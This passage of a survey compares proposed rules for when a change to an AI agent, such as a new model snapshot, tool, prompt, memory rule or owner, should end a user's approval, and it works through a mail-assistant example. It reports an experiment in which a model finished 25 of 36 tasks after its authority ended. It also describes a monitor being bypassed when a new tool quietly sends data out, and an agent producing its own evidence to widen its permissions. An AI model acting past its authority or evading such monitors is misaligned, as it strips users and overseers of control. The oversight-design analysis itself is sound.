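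1. The mail tool's supplier rewords the tool's description.
2. The supplier adds an optional `bcc` argument to the drafting tool, so a draft can include hidden recipients.
3. The assistant moves to a new snapshot of its model.
4. Her employer adds an instruction to send replies without waiting for her to review them.
5. The assistant saves a rule in its memory: "Urgent messages don't need confirmation."
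6. Another company buys the assistant's maker.

Some rules compare the changed agent with a fingerprint of its parts, while others compare it with a list of permitted effects or the results of earlier tests. The rules also differ in who decides whether a change ends the approval, and one lets the agent itself decide.

### A fingerprint of the agent

*Anumati* concerns agents that must accept another company's policy, such as a limit on how long they may keep data, to use its service. The agent records whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The service can then block only the functions that a disputed clause governs.

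Each record also contains the hash of the agent's model, tools and system prompt. Kadaboina, who designed the protocol, illustrates the need for it with an agent that runs GPT-4o and records that it understands a ban on aggregating data. If a fine-tuned model later replaced GPT-4o, it might interpret "aggregation" differently, and the old record would describe the understanding of a model no longer in use.

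Three kinds of change can trigger a new consent:

- Policy: the service publishes a new version of its policy, and the agent compares the two versions.
- Capability: the agent's hash changes, and the agent evaluates every clause again.
- Principal: the agent starts acting for a different person, and the whole process starts over.

A service can choose to end consent when its own policy changes, when the agent changes, or in both cases. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might choose both, while a low-risk service might ignore changes to the agent.

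The main weakness for the office worker is that the agent gives the new consent. If her employer edited the system prompt, the assistant would reread the mail service's policy and could accept it within seconds without telling her. The service keeps the official copy of the record, which protects it legally if someone later disputes what the agent agreed to.

The service also has to trust the hash, because the agent's own software reports it. A dishonest maker could replace the model and keep reporting the old hash. Even an honest maker could report an outdated hash by accident, since a provider can point an alias at a new snapshot without changing the model identifier.

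Kadaboina tested the protocol's logic with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events up to a set limit. The checker found no sequence in which an agent used the service after the service's hash changed without first consenting again. This result depends on the reported hash being accurate.

Any change that alters the hash ends the approval, however small. Kadaboina acknowledges that a minor prompt edit may not affect how an agent reads a policy, while a new model version almost certainly does, and leaves that distinction to a future version of the scheme. Needless triggers are less of a burden here than they would be with a person. In a demonstration with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the exchange took less than ten seconds. But a language model interpreted the clauses, so a second run could have produced a different record from the same policy, even with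 an identical hash.

### An effect ceiling and a transition envelope

A hash treats every change to the agent alike. Zhang and Zhang instead ask separately what the agent may bring about and which changes its approval should survive. In their model, an approval fixes three things:

- The effect ceiling, B, is everything the agent may ever bring about under this approval. For the mail assistant, B is reading the mailbox and saving drafts.
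- The initial permissions, P₀, can be narrower than B. The worker might start the assistant on a single folder.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the approval survives. Like a plan that a regulator approves in advance, it might allow new snapshots from the same provider but not a move to another provider.

Whenever the agent's software proposes new permissions, a monitor outside the agent's control applies the rule

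P = P_proposed ∩ B,

which keeps only the permissions that are also in B. If the assistant proposes to read, draft and send, it gets permission to read and draft. The assistant can always give up permissions. It can regain them, up to B, if it meets conditions set in the approval, such as passing a test. Only a new approval from the user can raise B.

The envelope works independently of the ceiling. If the assistant moved to another provider, the monitor would suspend it even though it could still only read and draft, because the worker had approved it with the old provider. If a new snapshot from the same provider proposed to send mail, the monitor would refuse that permission, and the assistant could keep drafting without interrupting the worker.

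Zhang and Zhang object to schemes in which an agent earns wider permissions through good performance. The agent's own work often produces the test results and error rates that such schemes rely on, so a manipulated agent might produce whatever evidence it needs. Good results can therefore widen its permissions only up to B. A dangerous permission inside B stays out of the agent's reach only if its release depends on something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an outside test.

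#### What the proof guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't extend its effects beyond the ceilings its user has approved. The core of the proof is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B.

An action's actual effects fall within the request that the monitor checked, the request falls within the current permissions, and those fall within the ceiling. The proof needs four assumptions:

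- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- The request the monitor checks covers everything the action will do.
- An agent that delegates work gives the other agent no more than its own permissions.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

They show how the second assumption can fail. A coding agent may run tests but not use the network. Its software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent runs a test whose output goes to the tool's server. The monitor detects only a local test and allows it, so data leaves the computer each time the agent repeats the test. A drafting tool that secretly copied each draft to an outside server would bypass the mail assistant's ceiling in the same way.

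Even if all four assumptions hold, the proof covers individual effects, not what they reveal together. An agent might read a secret under one approval and send a message under another. Each action would be within its ceiling, but the two combined could disclose the secret. The proof also doesn't establish that an action is what the user wanted.

#### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang classify changes by why they might make an old approval out of date. The examples here apply their classes to the mail assistant.

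| Class | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new snapshot, instruction or saved memory | Evaluate the agent again; continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | A new tool, or a new argument for an old one | Work out the possible effects again; reduce permissions or request a limited approval |
| Delegation | The assistant gives translation work to another agent | Allow the other agent only what its task needs |
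| Task or phase | The assistant moves from drafting to sending | Require an explicit step before the new phase |
| Trust context | Text from an email becomes a saved rule | Track where the rule came from; review it before important actions |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off confirmation prompts | Stop the agent; accept such changes only from outside it |

The classes overlap. A saved rule that began as text in an email belongs to both control state and trust context. No class automatically requires new approval, because the response depends on the ceiling and envelope the user accepted.

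These limits are difficult to choose because a high ceiling offers little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing them. An envelope can also allow two changes that are harmful only in combination. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent adds a software library and later edits a setting, which together open a network connection.

Zhang and Zhang's paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how often agents change in these ways or how many requests their rule would produce. They say a first study should count how many approvals survive a change, how often agents then act outside those approvals, how many harmless changes suspend an agent, and how often users have to approve again.

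### Whether the old tests still apply

An envelope that allows "tested snapshots" depends on what the tests covered. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes an agent's permissions depend on whether the evidence that justified them still applies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and has not expired. It is applicable if the conditions under which someone collected it still hold. A test report on the mail assistant's previous snapshot could be valid without being applicable to the new one.

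Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims such as "this model resists misleading emails". The user, the organization or a regulator sets a policy that determines which permissions those claims justify. The permissions can never exceed a ceiling set by the user, an idea Shajari credits to Zhang and Zhang.

Shajari's main example is an agent that trades shares. When a less-tested model replaces the one its maker tested, the old test results no longer apply, so the agent loses permission to place orders. It can still analyze shares and make recommendations, and a trader who accepts more risk might also let it trade with simulated money. The agent can therefore lose and regain permissions as the evidence changes, without a new decision from the user.

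An agent that learns can outgrow its tests without changing its model. In another example, the trading agent revises its memory and its method for placing orders, and a test of version 17 of its software no longer applies to version 18. Shajari describes three responses, which a company can combine:

- It can withdraw selected permissions until new tests justify them.
- It can keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
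- It can keep the old permissions if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of learning.

The evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed. If the trading agent's maker tested it only in calm markets, a crash could end its permission to trade. The mail assistant's tests might not cover a new kind of scam. Checking a fingerprint of the agent would not detect either case.

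Shajari distinguishes changes that require a check from changes that alter what the agent may do. A reworded tool description might require a repeat test because the model reads the description. If the assistant passed again, its permissions would stay the same, and there would be no reason to contact the worker.

This approach requires someone to record what each test depends on and to notice when those conditions change. Shajari leaves incomplete records and unknown changes as open research problems. The prototype ran only in a simulated trading system. The tests covered replacing a model but not an agent that learns while in use.

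### Triggers for testing and disclosure

A company can't check whether its tests still apply if its model provider hasn't told it about a change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would impose duties on providers:

- A capability trigger applies when a change shifts benchmark results beyond a set limit, greatly changes which requests the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability. The provider must evaluate the system again.
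- A drift trigger applies when the system's answers to a large set of fixed prompts change beyond a set limit. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as a system prompt, safety classifier, router or available tool. The provider must disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would cover changes that the EU's compute threshold misses, such as a new system prompt. But the proposed triggers apply to companies that provide models, so the office worker's employer could still edit its own instructions without telling anyone.

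The triggers would supply information that other rules need, for example by alerting the mail assistant's maker that its tests might be out of date, but none of them ends a user's approval. Abraham and Bucknall give only example limits and leave open how to set them. They also warn that providers could tune their models to the known tests while behavior changed elsewhere. Changing the test questions regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make such tuning harder.

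### The case for suspending an agent after every model change

Banks keep inventories of the mathematical models they use and validate each one before relying on it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) extends this practice to AI agents. When a provider releases a new version of an agent's underlying model, the bank suspends the agent, repeats the validation tests and restores the agent only if it passes. The bank also suspends an agent if the hash of its system prompt differs from the registered hash.

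Narayanan and Nagaraj's argument starts from who controls the change. A provider can replace a model on its own schedule, so an agent that a bank validated yesterday may run on different weights today without any decision by the bank. Checking the agent's outputs might not reveal a problem. They imagine a credit agent that keeps approving 73 percent of applications but for different reasons, which a later applicant could exploit.

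Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore also monitor the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. The bank converts examples of approved reasoning into lists of numbers, averages them, and measures how far later reasoning moves from that average. A new model may express the same reasoning differently, which would make the old average useless for comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they treat a large shift as a reason for review rather than proof of a fault.

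The strict rule would also address harm that an effect ceiling allows. Suppose the mail assistant's new model is easier to fool, and a scammer's email leads it to put a false bank account number in a draft. The assistant is permitted to save drafts, and the worker might send this one without noticing the error. Testing the new model before use could reveal this weakness, but a monitor that checks only effects would register only an ordinary saved draft.

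Suspending approval after every update also means that nobody has to guess which updates matter. OpenAI, for example, misjudged its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But that update had done well in tests, so a suspension followed by similar tests might only have delayed it.

#### How strict the rule would be for a mail assistant

Narayanan and Nagaraj forbid exceptions for the two riskiest of three tiers, which leaves room for exceptions in the lowest. They calculate an agent's risk score as

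R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is the possible harm, from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5, and T is the total points for the agent's tools, up to 20. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

Suppose a bank rated the mail assistant's possible harm at 5 and had a person check every draft, which would make its autonomy 1. The scoring system gives 0.5 points to a tool that only reads internal data and 2.5 to one that makes reversible changes, such as saving a draft. With both tools, the assistant would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.2, well inside Tier 3. If it could send mail without review, its autonomy would rise to 5. A sending tool would add 5 points if the bank counted sending as irreversible. The score would then be 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 8, or 18.2, which would move the assistant to Tier 2.

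Under the recommended settings, the bank would check Tier 3 agents for new models and changed prompts only once a week, so a drafting assistant could run on a new model for several days before the bank suspended it. For Tier 1 agents, the bank would check for new models every hour and compare the prompt each time the agent ran.

#### What suspension would cost

An agent that used the `deepseek-chat` alias would have been suspended about every two months at the pace of releases that Abraham and Bucknall recorded. Each new baseline would require at least 500 examples of reasoning in Tier 1 or 50 in Tier 3, and people would have to check a tenth of them. The bank could avoid some of these suspensions by pinning a snapshot, but only until the provider retired it.

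If an agent fails its tests, the bank also blocks every agent that depends on it. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose which agent failed, and they used artificial data and no real language model. The simulation shows that blocks spread as intended, but not how often a new model makes an agent less safe or whether the tests would detect it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists a new model or prompt among the events that can justify revoking an agent's access. It recommends new approval or narrower permissions when an agent gains a tool, a tool's schema changes, or the agent delegates work to another agent. This recommendation is stricter about tools than the schema-widening rule.

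### The case for looking only at effects

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) argues that a new version is a reason to inspect an agent's plan but not, by itself, a reason to abandon it. In its example, an agent is about to issue a refund of 80, which is within its limit. Several records then change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The limit becomes 90 | The refund goes ahead |
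| The customer's display name changes | The agent updates the name and continues |
| The limit becomes 50 | The system blocks the refund |
| Someone else has already issued the refund | The system blocks the refund |

Every change gives a record a new version number, so a rule triggered by version numbers would stop the agent after every change. The paper is about the records a plan relies on, not the agent itself, but its argument extends to agents. A new snapshot of the agent would end an approval only if it undermined something the approval depended on.

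*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a new action needs no new approval if it is covered by a decision the user has already made. If the agent needs more access, it should make a separate request explaining what the access would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists.

The strongest reason to judge changes by their effects is that people can understand effects. The office worker knows whether she wants an assistant to send mail in her name, but the name and date of a model snapshot mean nothing to her. If the assistant can only read and draft, that limit holds for every model its maker tries. She would see few requests for consent, and the maker could install a safer model immediately.

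Limits on effects are less useful when the permitted effects can still do harm. If a user lets an assistant read her whole mailbox, the same permission covers answering a customer and building a profile of her. Limits set separately for each agent can also allow more than the user intended. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user wants one item, but two agents each have permission to buy one, so together they can buy two. A limit shared by both agents would prevent this.

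The strict view and the effects view conflict less than they appear to. Narayanan and Nagaraj send a changed agent to testers, but their procedure doesn't require consent from the person it works for. The mail assistant's maker could test every new snapshot and still ask the worker only about new effects. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should stop running during the tests. Stopping an agent that makes credit decisions is reasonable, because a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed. If the user reads every draft an assistant writes, the old snapshot can usually keep running until the new one passes.

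### When an approval ends during a task

Whichever rule applies, ending an approval protects the user only if the agent stops. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the instructions allowed an agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. A GPT model nevertheless completed 25 of 36 tasks after losing the authority to do so. When given a tool to check its current status, it used the tool in 34 of the 36 tasks and completed only two without authority.

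Two is still too many for an irreversible action, so the final check should not depend on the agent. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's permissions. If the trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and its limit falls before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42, and a gateway rejects the order because it carries the old number. The same method could stop an email waiting to go out, but not one that an outside mail service has already accepted.

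An immediate stop can also leave a task half finished. Kadaboina suggests a grace period in which agents could finish tasks already under way but not start new ones, and leaves the details open. A grace period seems acceptable when a policy has been reworded, but not when the user has withdrawn permission for the action itself.

### Six changes to the mail assistant

The table applies each rule to the six changes. The fingerprint column assumes that the service requires new consent whenever the agent changes. The ceiling and envelope column assumes an envelope that allows reworded descriptions and tested snapshots from the same provider. The last column applies the effect ceiling alone. A dagger (†) marks an answer inferred from a rule's general terms; the other answers follow directly from the rule as written.

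| Change | Fingerprint | Ceiling and envelope | Test evidence | Disclosure triggers | Strict suspension | Effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded tool description | Agent consents again† | Continues† | Continues if old tests still apply† | Provider documents any large drift† | Continues† | Continues† |
| New `bcc` argument | Agent consents again† | Blocks `bcc` if the ceiling limits recipients† | May block `bcc` until tested† | Provider discloses a change to its own tools† | Continues† | Blocks `bcc` if the approval limits recipients† |
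| New snapshot | Agent consents again if the model identifier changes | Continues after testing | Loses permissions that old tests no longer justify | Provider tests again after a large change | Stops until it passes new tests | Continues† |
| Instruction to send without review | Agent consents again | Blocks sending until the worker approves it | Blocks sending until the worker approves it | Provider discloses changes to its own prompt | Stops until someone reviews the prompt | Blocks sending until the worker approves it |
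| Learned memory rule | Continues† | Continues only if the envelope allows it | Keeps or loses permissions, depending on the tests | Provider documents any large drift† | Continues unless written reasoning drifts† | Continues, but can't send† |
| New owner | Continues† | Stops if the envelope names the owner† | Continues unless the policy names the owner† | No trigger† | Continues† | Continues† |

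Only the rules with a ceiling would require asking the worker about the instruction to send. Under the fingerprint rule, the assistant would accept the mail service's policy again on its own. Suspension would bring in a reviewer, who might know that the employer wanted the change but not that the worker had agreed only to drafts.

Whether the new `bcc` argument needs fresh consent depends on the wording of the ceiling. A ceiling of "read and draft" would allow it, because the assistant would still only save drafts. But the worker might send a draft without noticing its hidden recipient. The schema-widening rule would require her consent before the assistant could use `bcc`. If the ceiling limited drafts to people already in the conversation, she wouldn't need to be asked, because the monitor would block drafts to anyone else.

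The memory rule is harmless while the assistant can't send messages. But if the worker gave it permission to send them a year later, it might send urgent ones without confirmation because of a rule she had never seen. So someone should review an agent's saved rules before widening its permissions. A request that mentioned only the new sending tool would omit the rule that determined how the assistant would use it.

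None of the rules reliably ends an approval when the assistant's maker is sold, even though the worker may have trusted only the original company. The principal trigger applies when the agent starts working for a different person, and here it still works for the same worker. Tests of the software would give the same results the day after the sale, and its effects would stay the same too. An envelope could name the original company and end the approval if it changed hands, but a monitor can't detect a sale from the assistant's behavior. The information would have to come from the seller, the buyer or a public register.
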